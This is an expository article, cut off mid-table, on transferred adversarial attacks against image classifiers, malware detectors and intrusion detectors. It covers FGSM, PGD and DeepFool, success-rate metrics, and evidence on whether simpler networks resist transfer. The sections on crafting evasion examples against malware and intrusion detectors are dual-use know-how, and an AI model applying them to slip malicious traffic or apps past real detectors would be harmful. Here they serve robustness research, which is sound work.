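# Network Architecture and Vulnerability to Transferred Adversarial Attacks

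## What a transferred attack is and how vulnerability to it is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and small changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a trained network return the wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example to cause an error in a network that has already been trained. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training itself.

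In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network under attack and computes the change to the picture directly on it. Attackers seldom have that knowledge outside the laboratory, but an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, even ones with a different design or different training data. In a transferred attack, the attacker therefore runs a white-box attack on a network they can inspect (the source) and submits the resulting picture to the network they want to fool (the target). Many papers call the source the "surrogate" or "substitute" and the target the "victim".

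Some target networks resist transferred attacks better than others. One proposed explanation is that simple designs are more resistant than large, intricate or recent ones. Testing this explanation requires knowing how the attack works, how the results are tabulated and what "simple" means.

### Attacks that spend a budget and attacks that stop early

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. The input gradient shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and how quickly the loss would rise.

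Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's sign for each pixel value, and ε sets the size of the step. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, a pixel value of 120 on a scale of 0 to 255 becomes 128 or 112. All the values can change at once, each by no more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, such a step shifts the output by ε·m·n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the effects of individually trivial changes add up.

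FGSM computes the gradient once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, with a fresh gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it this form:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues also started the search from many random points within the limit, since a single run may end at a poor solution. Other papers call nearly the same procedure iterative FGSM.

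Extra steps make an attack stronger on the source but not necessarily on the target. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on one network, ResNet-50, and tried them on another, VGG-16. One FGSM step fooled the source on 49.2% of the adversarial pictures and the target on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps fooled the source on 99.6% but the target on only 36.5%.

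FGSM and PGD both work within a fixed budget ε and raise the loss as far as they can. Minimum-distance attacks have a different aim, the smallest change that alters the source's label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wrote the problem as

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

where r is the change, ‖r‖₂ its ordinary Euclidean length and k(x) the label that the source gives to x. DeepFool treats the source as if it were linear around the current picture, moves to the nearest point where the label would then change, and repeats until it does change. A final stretch of 2% carries the picture just over the boundary. In their tests the changes were about five times smaller than FGSM's on average. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also keeps the change small. It minimises the size of the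 change together with a penalty for not yet having reached the wrong label.

Making the smallest change that fools the source is a handicap in transfer. Suppose that in some direction the source's boundary lies 2 units from the picture and the target's lies 3 units away. DeepFool stops at 2.04, and the target's answer doesn't change. An attack with a budget of 4 units in the same direction can cross both boundaries. *TREND* (2020) reports that PGD examples transferred more readily than those of DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner, which the source misclassified with low confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong label's score must lead. Raising κ improved transfer but required a larger change. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, chose maximum-confidence attacks for the same reason. A low success rate under a minimum-distance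 attack may therefore reflect where the attack stopped, and is little evidence of how well the target would resist a stronger one.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network returns the specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. ("Targeted" refers to that label, not to the target network.) Targeted attacks transfer much less often, so success rates for the two kinds are not comparable. The rates below are for untargeted attacks unless otherwise noted.

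### Reading a source-by-target matrix

Studies of transfer usually take a set of networks, create adversarial examples against each one (the source), and test them on each of the others (the targets). Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, did this with 18 networks, which gives 18 × 17 = 306 ordered pairs. They present the results in a square matrix with a row for each source and a column for each target. Some papers swap the rows and columns, so readers need to check the axis labels.

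The following matrix is invented. Each cell gives the percentage of adversarial pictures from the row's network that fool the column's network.

| Source | Target P | Target Q | Target R | Mean over other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Q | 20 | 99 | 30 | 25 |
| R | 10 | 40 | 97 | 25 |
| Mean over other sources | 15 | 50 | 40 | |

The diagonal holds the white-box attacks, where source and target are the same network, and the means exclude it. Row P shows how often attacks computed on P fool the other networks. The mean is 55%, the highest of the three, so P is the best source. Column P shows how often P is fooled by attacks computed on the other networks. This happens 15% of the time on average, the lowest figure in the bottom row, so P is also the most resistant target.

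The phrase "P has high transferability" can mean either that attacks computed on P often fool other networks (a row) or that attacks computed on other networks often fool P (a column). Su and colleagues report that adversarial examples from VGG networks transfer unusually well, which is a finding about rows. The columns show whether VGG networks are themselves easy to fool. The error rate in one direction can't be inferred from the rate in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two classifiers of handwritten digits, one of which had adversarial examples in its training data. Attacks computed on the ordinary classifier caused errors on 19.6% of pictures in the specially trained one, compared with 40.9% when the attacks were computed on the specially trained classifier and tested on the ordinary one.

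A column mean also depends on which sources it includes. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that resistance to one transferred attack need not mean resistance in general, because success depends heavily on how similar the source and target are. Averaging can hide these differences between sources. In the invented matrix, Q's mean is 50%, but an attacker who could try both P and R on every picture would fool it on at least 60% of pictures, and possibly on all of them if the two sources succeed on different pictures.

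Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured the gap between average and best-case attack success on 60 networks that tell genuine faces from manipulated ones. Their two attacks succeeded 7.21% and 19.52% of the time on average across sources. Choosing the best combination of source and attack for each picture raised the success rate to 64.48%, even after excluding sources that shared the target's exact design or were trained on all of the manipulated images in its training set.

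### The denominator

Each cell of such a matrix is a share, but papers use different denominators to calculate it. Wang and colleagues divide the number of adversarial pictures that the target misclassifies by the total number of adversarial pictures. Su and colleagues also divide by the total, including pictures that failed on the source. Under this rule, a picture that the target would have misclassified without the attack can count as a success.

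Mamede and colleagues divide only by the pictures that the target classified correctly before the attack, so as to separate the damage from errors that were already there. The choice can reverse a ranking. Take 1,000 pictures and two targets, and assume that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 600 | 800 |
| Lost to the attack | 120 | 240 |
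| Still correct | 480 | 560 |
| Errors as a share of all 1,000 | 52% | 44% |
| Losses as a share of those first correct | 20% | 30% |

Over all pictures A looks worse. Over the pictures that each network first got right, B is the more vulnerable.

The choice of denominator matters for the claim about simple networks because many of them have low clean accuracy (the share of unaltered pictures they classify correctly). PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, a catalogue of trained networks, lists a clean accuracy on the standard ImageNet benchmark of 56.5% for AlexNet, a shallow network from 2012, and 81.1% for ViT-B/16, a much newer vision transformer. If the denominator is all pictures, AlexNet's error rate is almost 25 percentage points higher than ViT-B/16's even without an attack.

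Dividing by the target's own correct answers also has a weakness, because it scores each target on a different set of pictures. Suppose A classifies 600 pictures correctly and loses 120 of them to the attack. B classifies the same 600 and another 200 correctly, and loses 120 from each group. Both networks lose 20% of the pictures they share, but B loses 30% overall because of the other 200, which may be harder.

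*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this by scoring only pictures that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. This makes the test set smaller and probably easier. Su and colleagues, for example, found 327 pictures that all 18 of their networks classified correctly.

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) includes another success rate, whose denominator is only the examples that fooled the source. If an attack fools the source on 100 of 1,000 pictures and the target on 50 of those 100, it scores 50%, whatever its results on the other 900. Instead of using success rates, some studies score a network by the size of the change needed to fool it.

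### The networks and four meanings of "simple"

Most of the networks in these comparisons are convolutional, meaning their layers slide small filters across the picture to detect local patterns. AlexNet has five such layers, followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer. VGG networks follow the same plan but have more layers and use 3×3 filters throughout. SqueezeNet uses many 1×1 filters to reduce the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which makes very deep networks trainable. DenseNets connect each layer to all later layers in the same block. RegNets have widths and depths that follow a simple numerical rule. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses a mechanism called attention, rather than convolution, to relate every patch to every other.

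PyTorch lists these sizes and clean accuracies for one version of each:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.1 | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 | 71.6% |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 1.2 | 58.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 78.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 74.4% |
| RegNet X-32GF | 107.8 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 81.1% |

Which of these networks is simplest depends on what "simple" means. SqueezeNet has the fewest parameters, about a fiftieth as many as AlexNet. AlexNet has far fewer layers than ResNet-152, 8 compared with 152, but almost the same number of parameters. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers but fewer parameters than either. "Simple" can also mean a plain design, with one layer after another and no shortcuts or branches. VGG-16 has this kind of design, but it has more parameters than any other network in the table.

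In the fourth sense, complexity depends on how a network is trained. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Demontis and colleagues varied settings of this kind to produce simpler and more complex versions of the same type of classifier. Two networks with identical layers and parameter counts can therefore differ in complexity. A result about strong regularisation alone is not enough to predict whether AlexNet will resist a transferred attack better than ResNet-152.

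## Why a simpler target might resist: the size and direction of input gradients

The main theoretical argument that simpler targets resist transferred attacks comes from Demontis and colleagues, who derived a formula for how much such an attack raises the target's loss. The increase depends on the size of the target's input gradient, which does not depend on the source, and on how closely the source's and target's gradients align. Strong regularisation tends to shrink a classifier's input gradients, so a strongly regularised target's loss should rise less, other things being equal. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), a later study of image networks, cites this argument.

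### From a change on the source to a loss on the target

Let ℓ(x) be the target's loss on an input x with its correct label, and let g be the target's input gradient at x. The attacker adds a change δ, and the target's loss becomes ℓ(x + δ). For a small change, a straight-line approximation is close to the true value:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g

The dot product δ · g multiplies the change in each pixel value by the gradient's entry for that value and adds up the results.

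The attacker can't see g, so they use the source's gradient, ĝ. Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. Under the same approximation, the change that raises the source's loss most uses the whole budget and points along ĝ:

δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂

Substituting this change into the target's approximation gives the increase in the target's loss:

Δℓ = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂

A dot product equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them. The source's length therefore cancels:

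Δℓ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(ĝ, g)

The increase in the target's loss is the budget ε times the size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖₂, times the cosine of the angle between the source's and target's gradients. The source's gradient affects this increase only through its direction. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the increase can't exceed ε · ‖g‖₂. A white-box attack reaches this limit because the source and target are the same network, which makes the angle zero.

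Take an input with only two values, a source gradient in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a budget of 0.5. The attacker's change is (0.3, 0.4), whatever the target. Three targets with different gradients respond as follows:

| Target | Gradient | Gradient size | Alignment | Loss increase, transferred | Loss increase, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | (10, 0) | 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
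| C | (8, −6) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For C the sum is 0.3 × 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, so the transferred attack leaves C's loss unchanged even though its gradient is twice the size of A's. In a white-box test, B and C would appear equally vulnerable and A the safest, but C is the safest against this source. A large gradient makes a large increase in loss from a transferred attack possible but doesn't guarantee it.

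The type of budget also matters. FGSM limits the change in each value separately, so its change here would be (0.5, 0.5). The losses of A, B and C would rise by 3.5, 5 and 1, so the attack would now affect C. The relevant gradient size for such attacks is the sum of the absolute entries, which gives white-box ceilings of 3.5, 5 and 7. Demontis and colleagues note that the same reasoning holds for these budgets, with a slightly different definition of alignment.

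An attack can raise a target's loss without causing an error. The paper studied classifiers with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and used the loss −y · f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's score. The answer is correct as long as this loss is negative. If A's loss starts at −2, an increase of 2.5 changes its predicted label, but if B's loss starts at −4, an increase of 3 does not. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on how far the target started from an error, as well as on gradient size and alignment.

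### Why regularisation shrinks gradients, and where the comparison stops

The link to regularisation is clearest in a linear classifier. Its score is f(x) = w · x + b, so the input gradient of the loss −y · f(x) is −y · w. The gradient's size is the size of the weights, so a penalty on large weights reduces it. In a neural network, the input gradient depends on the weights of all the layers, so the link is looser. Demontis and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of weight decay, which penalises large weights. The average gradient size and the error rate under attack fell as the penalty grew.

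However, gradient size depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. Under the loss −y · f(x), multiplying all the scores by ten makes the gradients ten times as large. It also makes the classifier's distance from an error, measured in loss, ten times as large, so no attack becomes more or less effective. Two kinds of classifier may have scores on quite different scales for reasons unrelated to robustness.

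The paper therefore limits comparisons of complexity to models trained with the same learning algorithm. Complexity here means the capacity to fit the training data, which the user controls through settings such as regularisation strength or the number of hidden neurons. According to the paper, nobody can conclude that a linear classifier is more vulnerable than a neural network just from its larger input gradients. The theory covers one network trained with and without weight decay, but not two different designs.

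Gradient alignment has no such restriction, because multiplying a gradient by ten doesn't change its direction. But alignment has to be measured against a particular source, and the same target can align well with one source and badly with another. Why different networks' gradients align at all is a separate question about the features they learn.

The third measure in the paper, the variability of the loss landscape, concerns only the source. Imagine training the source many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same population, and recording its loss at one fixed input. The variability is the variance of those losses:

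V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

Here ℓ̂ is the source's loss and E is the average over training samples. If V is large, the weak point an attacker finds may arise by chance from one training sample, and the target may not share it. Low-complexity models have less variable losses and usually make better sources. Testing with a set of poor sources can make every target look resistant.

Later theory adds curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) uses an upper limit on the probability of transfer that separates each model's contribution. With the other terms fixed, the limit rises with the size of the gradients, their curvature and the similarity between the two models' gradients. This supports the view that small gradients help a target resist, without assuming that the loss changes linearly with the input. But the actual probability of transfer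 may be well below the limit, even for a target with large gradients.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied a lower limit on transferability that depends on smoothness (low curvature) and gradient similarity. They focused on source models, and their findings partly disagree with those of Demontis and colleagues. Sources trained on heavily perturbed adversarial examples were smoother than ordinary ones, but attacks computed on them transferred less well because their gradients had become less similar to the target's. A training method that improves either smoothness or gradient similarity may therefore worsen the other.

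### The experiments on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks. The digit task used images of 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixel values, scaled to between 0 and 1. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each source on a different 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test images. They repeated the experiment ten times with new random splits of the data. The attacks could change every pixel, but the Euclidean length ε of the total change to an image could be at most 5.

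For every learning algorithm they trained a high-complexity model and a low-complexity one with similar clean accuracy:

| Learning algorithm | High complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | C = 100 | C = 0.01 |
| SVM with a curved boundary | C = 100 | C = 1 |
| Logistic classifier | C = 10 | C = 1 |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1 | α = 10 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers of 50 neurons | no weight decay | weight decay of 0.01 |
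| Random forest, 30 decision trees | unlimited depth | depth of at most 8 |

An SVM is trained to find a boundary with a wide gap between the two classes. Logistic and ridge classifiers are linear, like the plain SVM, but minimise different losses. A smaller C or a larger α means stronger regularisation. A random forest combines the votes of decision trees, each of which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on single values. Forests have no usable gradient, so they served only as targets. That left ten sources and twelve targets.

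The malware task used DREBIN, which contains about 120,000 legitimate Android apps and 5,000 malicious ones. Each app is described by which features it has, such as permissions and suspicious web addresses. The experiment used the 5,000 most informative features, with 30,000 apps for training and 66,944 for testing. The attacks were run on 1,000 malicious apps from the test set. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none, since a removal might break the malware. The settings were otherwise nearly the same, except that the neural networks had 200 neurons per hidden layer and the low-complexity version had a weight decay of 0.005. Each detector was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps, and the measure of an attack's success was the share of malicious apps that the detector missed.

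In the white-box tests, the low-complexity model had smaller gradients and fewer errors than the high-complexity model in all five pairs that have gradients. For the SVM with a curved boundary, slides by Demontis and colleagues list average gradient sizes of 0.16 at high complexity and 0.08 at low complexity. Its white-box error rates on digits at ε = 1 were 17% and 10%, respectively. The linear SVM had a far larger gap, with error rates of 96% and 19%.

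Binomial tests of these differences counted how often one member of a pair did worse over the ten repetitions. The p-value was below 0.01 for every pair, both on digits at ε = 1 and on malware with five added features. With ten repetitions, a value that low means that the high-complexity model did worse every time. The repetitions reused the same two datasets, so they show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but not that it holds for other tasks.

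All of these tests of target complexity used white-box attacks. A second set of tests used transferred attacks, but compared high- and low-complexity sources rather than targets. Attacks from low-complexity sources transferred better, with p-values below 0.01 on digits and at most 0.02 on malware. The paper has no significance test for the claim that a low-complexity target resists transferred attacks better.

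### What the transfer matrices show about targets

The columns of the published matrices contain the relevant numbers. The following table gives error rates for each target, with the high-complexity version first. The transferred figures are averages over all ten sources, each trained on its own full-size training set. The digit attacks use ε = 2, and the malware attacks add at most ten features.

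| Target | Digits, white-box | Digits, transferred | Malware, white-box | Malware, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 100% / 79% | 56% / 40% | 100% / 56% | 71% / 23% |
| Logistic | 100% / 98% | 57% / 55% | 97% / 90% | 58% / 44% |
| Ridge | 100% / 100% | 68% / 62% | 100% / 92% | 25% / 18% |
| SVM, curved boundary | 81% / 66% | 31% / 27% | 73% / 34% | 22% / 15% |
| Neural network | 90% / 73% | 43% / 37% | 83% / 65% | 41% / 30% |
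| Random forest | – | 53% / 53% | – | 6% / 6% |

In every pair that has gradients, the low-complexity target made fewer errors on average under transferred attacks. On digits, ten sources and five pairs give 50 comparisons. The low-complexity target had the lower error rate in 43 of them and the same rate, to the nearest percentage point, in the other seven. This is good evidence that regularisation helps a target resist transferred attacks, within one learning algorithm and at this budget.

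The pattern is weaker at smaller budgets. At ε = 1 on digits, the two SVMs with curved boundaries both averaged 4.7%, and the low-complexity neural network did slightly worse than the high-complexity one, at 9.1% against 8.4%. Part of the reason is that these rates count all test inputs, including those misclassified before the attack. The low-complexity network started with an error rate of about 2%, and the high-complexity one with about 1%. On malware the starting gap was larger, 11% against 5%. With five added features the rates rose to 19.4% and 18.5%, so the low-complexity network still had the higher rate, although the attacks added fewer errors to it.

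The effect is also much smaller under transferred attacks than under white-box ones. For the linear SVM on digits at ε = 1, regularisation cut the white-box error rate from 96% to 19% but the transferred rate only from 18% to 9%. Gradient alignment helps to explain this, because regularisation made the targets' gradients smaller but also more similar to the sources' gradients. Averaged over the ten sources, the alignment was 0.24 for the high-complexity SVM and 0.61 for the low-complexity one. The low-complexity model also had the higher average in the other four pairs; for the neural networks, the averages were 0.50 for the high-complexity model and 0.57 for the low-complexity one.

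These two effects work against each other. For the SVM with a curved boundary, average alignment was 0.50 at high complexity and 0.59 at low complexity. Based on gradient size alone, the low-complexity version's loss should rise half as much as the high-complexity version's. Accounting for alignment raises that to about 0.6 times as much, though this is a rough estimate because it multiplies averages. A simpler target has an advantage under transferred attacks only if its gradients shrink by more than their alignment improves.

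In the malware results, the high-complexity ridge classifier is a real counterpart to target C. It was among the weakest targets against white-box attacks but one of the strongest against attacks transferred from other kinds of model. A white-box attack that added ten features got every malicious app past it. Attacks computed on the two ridge sources got 68% and 80% past it, while attacks from the eight other sources got between 10% and 19% past, not far above the 8% it missed without any attack. Its gradient alignment with both linear SVMs was just 0.03.

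Alignment predicted transfer well across the whole set. Its correlation with the ratio of transferred to white-box error was 0.91 on digits and 0.69 on malware, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The paper recommends it as a quick measure because it requires only the two gradients, without running an attack. A defender can use it to compare likely source models, but an attacker can't calculate it without access to the target.

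The ranking in the table also changes when different learning algorithms are compared. Nonlinear models were on the whole less vulnerable than linear ones. On digits, the neural network with no weight decay had an average error rate of 43% under transferred attacks, lower than that of every linear classifier except the strongly regularised SVM. A neural network is more complex than a logistic classifier by ordinary standards, with more parameters, more layers and a boundary that can bend. Reading the theory as a general rule in favour of simple designs would therefore rank these two the wrong way round.

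Random forests fit the theory least. At ε = 1 on digits they were the weakest targets, with error rates of 43% to 54% depending on the source, while no other target's rate was above 28%. Inspection of the trees showed that some of their splits were very fragile. One tree predicted "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and "9" if not, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Trees take their thresholds from values in the training data, so a pixel that is nearly always black in one class gets a threshold very close to black. Because the attack alters almost every pixel a little, it is likely to cross at least one such threshold on every path through a tree.

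On malware, random forests were the most resistant target. The attack changes only a few features, so it seldom affects enough trees to alter the vote. Even with 30 added features, the forests missed no more than 15% of the malware, compared with 5% before the attack. On digits, their ranking depended on the attack budget. At ε = 5 they averaged about 63%, while every other target was above 80%. Limiting the depth of the trees made almost no difference in either task. For forests, the type of change the attacker could make mattered much more than the model's complexity.

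Two later image studies bear on the theory, though neither tests it directly. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that adversarial images from many sources and attacks transferred better to a VGG-16 network when that network's input gradient on them was larger. This agrees with the formula, but the study compared images on a single target, so it can't show that a network with smaller gradients is safer than another network. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* compared targets, classing VGG as the higher-complexity network and ResNet as the lower, and found VGG the most vulnerable to attacks from AlexNet and ResNet. That fits the theory's prediction, but VGG and ResNet are different designs, and the theory doesn't justify ranking them by complexity.

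### Depth, features and activation in intrusion detection

Some of the strongest claims for simple neural networks come from computer security. A network intrusion detection system, which may itself be a neural network, labels each record of traffic on a computer network as normal or malicious. A record has perhaps a hundred features, far fewer than the number of pixel values in a photograph.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, trained five neural networks with one to five hidden layers on a dataset called CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using 78 features. They then attacked each with FGSM. All five caught at least 99.9% of malicious records before the attack. The share they caught under attack, known as recall, fell as follows:

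| Hidden layers | Recall at ε = 0.06 | Recall at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between one layer and five is very large, though the decline isn't quite steady, since four layers did slightly better than three at the larger budget. The networks also differed in width. The single hidden layer had 64 neurons, while the two deepest networks each included a layer of 512. Counting the connections gives roughly 5,100 parameters for the shallowest network and 153,000 for the deepest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

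The effect disappeared when the same five designs were trained on images of all ten MNIST digits. At ε = 0.1, the network with one hidden layer had the lowest accuracy, 35.3%, and the one with four layers had the highest, 50.1%. At ε = 0.04, all five were between 73% and 77%. The paper suggests that an image gives the attacker so many values to change that even a shallow network is vulnerable, whereas each extra layer adds more to the risk when there are few features. It doesn't test that explanation separately, for example by training on digit images with fewer pixels. The result for traffic records therefore gives no reason to expect shallow image classifiers to be more resistant.

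A later, larger study, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), covered about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the dataset. It varied the number of hidden layers from one to five and the number of features from 12 to 123. It also compared three activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output, and networks trained with and without dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random neurons during training. The study tested each network against FGSM, PGD and another iterative form of FGSM at several budgets, and measured the share of adversarial examples that turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

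Average attack success rose with depth for all three attacks. It also rose with the number of features, but only from 30 upwards. At ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, networks with 12 features were more vulnerable than those with 30. The proposed explanation is that when a network relies on a few very informative features, any change to them is likely to matter. Dropout made little difference, which weakens the case for a general link between regularisation and robustness, although dropout does not directly penalise weights or gradients.

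The formula may partly explain the rise from 30 features upwards. FGSM can change every feature by up to ε, so the white-box ceiling is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Each added feature adds another entry to that sum, which raises the ceiling unless the existing entries shrink enough to compensate.

The best combination was one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function. At ε = 0.5, attacks on this network succeeded less than 30% of the time. The comparison networks had four and five layers, used all the features and had adversarial examples in their training data, a standard defence. Attacks on them succeeded more than 50% and 60% of the time with ReLU, and nearly always with the other two activation functions. Depth and feature count both differ in this comparison, so it supports the combination as a whole rather than shallowness alone.

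Both studies used white-box attacks, so neither measured transfer. The 2026 paper explicitly assumes white-box access, and the 2025 experiments used FGSM attacks computed separately for each network.

White-box results still have some bearing on transfer because, in the straight-line approximation, no transferred attack can be stronger than the best white-box attack with the same budget. If a shallow detector withstands that white-box attack, it should withstand transferred ones too. Consistent with this, no transferred attack in Demontis and colleagues' digit matrices beat the white-box attack on the same target. But a deep detector's vulnerability to white-box attacks doesn't mean that transferred attacks will be as effective. The five-layer network that caught nothing under its own FGSM attack could, like the high-complexity ridge classifier, be hard to fool with transferred attacks.

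The ceiling also holds only if the white-box attack finds the worst change, and there is reason to doubt that it does for ReLU. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. A ReLU neuron's output and derivative are both zero for negative inputs, so part of the gradient that the attacker needs vanishes. The network may still misclassify nearby inputs, but the attack has more trouble finding them. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing the gradient on a source model with a smoother loss. Demontis and colleagues mention this as one way a transferred attack can do more harm than a white-box one. Low white-box success due to masking is therefore poor evidence of resistance to transfer.

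Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, did use transferred attacks. The source was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Alatawi applied eight attacks to it, including PGD and several minimum-distance attacks, and tried the results on 14 other detectors trained on a different collection of traffic records. Recall before and after the attacks was as follows for six of them:

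| Target | Recall before | Recall after | Share of original recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (100 decision trees, trained in sequence) | 98% | 87% | 11% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 91% | 80% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 67% | 14% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43% | 36% | 16% |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 97% | 65% | 33% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 97% | 61% | 37% |

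The figures after the attack come from a test set that mixes adversarial and unaltered records, so the losses on adversarial records alone are probably larger.

The neural network with one hidden layer did well. The source network's recall fell further, from 92% to 57%, but the attacks on it were white-box, so the two results don't show that one hidden layer resists transfer better than two. Linear discriminant analysis lost only seven percentage points of recall, the least of these six models. But it missed more than half of the malicious records before any attack, and it lost a larger share of its initial recall than LightGBM or the network with one hidden layer.

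Simplicity doesn't explain how the other detectors ranked. LightGBM and the random forest each combine 100 trees, yet one lost 11% of its recall and the other 33%. Quadratic discriminant analysis, a compact statistical method with a curved boundary, lost the most. All the attacks came from a single source, so a different source might produce another ranking. The study also includes only one neural network among the targets. Testing the claim about depth would require computing attacks on several sources and applying them, at the same budgets, to detectors that differ only in their number of layers.

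## The 2025 study that found simpler networks more robust

Demontis and colleagues' theory can't rank networks of different designs, such as AlexNet and ResNet-152. Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared such networks experimentally in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They computed attacks on each of 20 convolutional networks, tried each attack on the other 19, and concluded that simpler networks are more robust against transferred attacks.

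Two problems cast doubt on that conclusion. The networks that scored as robust have few layers and low clean accuracy, but many have very large numbers of parameters. More seriously, the study never defines the success rate it uses to rank targets. Several of its results make more sense if the rate counts pictures that the target still classified correctly, which would reverse the ranking.

### The networks, the attacks and the result

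Klause and Bunzel of Fraunhofer SIT, a German information security research institute, released the study in January 2025. All their networks come from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. They used AlexNet, four ResNets, three DenseNets, four RegNets, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, a small network designed for phones by automated search. They also used VGG networks with 11, 16 and 19 layers, each with and without batch normalisation (BN), which rescales the values inside a network and makes it easier to train.

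The attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. There are nine methods, five of which the study ran in both targeted and untargeted form, making 14 settings:

- FGSM, PGD and Auto Conjugate Gradient, which follow the source's gradient. The last resembles PGD but also uses earlier steps to choose each new direction.
- Three minimum-distance attacks: DeepFool and two versions of Carlini and Wagner's. One version (L2) measures the change by its Euclidean length, the other (L0) by the number of pixels altered.
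- Spatial Transformation, which shifts and rotates the whole picture.
- Square Attack and Boundary Attack, which use only the source's answers and not its gradient.

Twenty networks give 380 ordered pairs of source and target, and testing each pair in 14 settings gives 5,320 results. The table lists the mean success rate that Klause and Bunzel report for each target, next to PyTorch's parameter counts and clean accuracies for the original weights.

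| Target | Mean reported success | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet1_1 | 68.02% | 1.2 | 58.2% |
| AlexNet | 70.94% | 61.1 | 56.5% |
| VGG11_BN | 75.49% | 132.9 | 70.4% |
| VGG11 | 76.12% | 132.9 | 69.0% |
| VGG16 | 76.39% | 138.4 | 71.6% |
| VGG16_BN | 77.44% | 138.4 | 73.4% |
| VGG19 | 77.61% | 143.7 | 72.4% |
| MNASNet0_5 | 78.44% | 2.2 | 67.7% |
| VGG19_BN | 78.46% | 143.7 | 74.2% |
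| ResNet18 | 79.08% | 11.7 | 69.8% |
| RegNet_X_400MF | 80.15% | 5.5 | 72.8% |
| RegNet_X_800MF | 80.71% | 7.3 | 75.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 82.74% | 8.0 | 74.4% |
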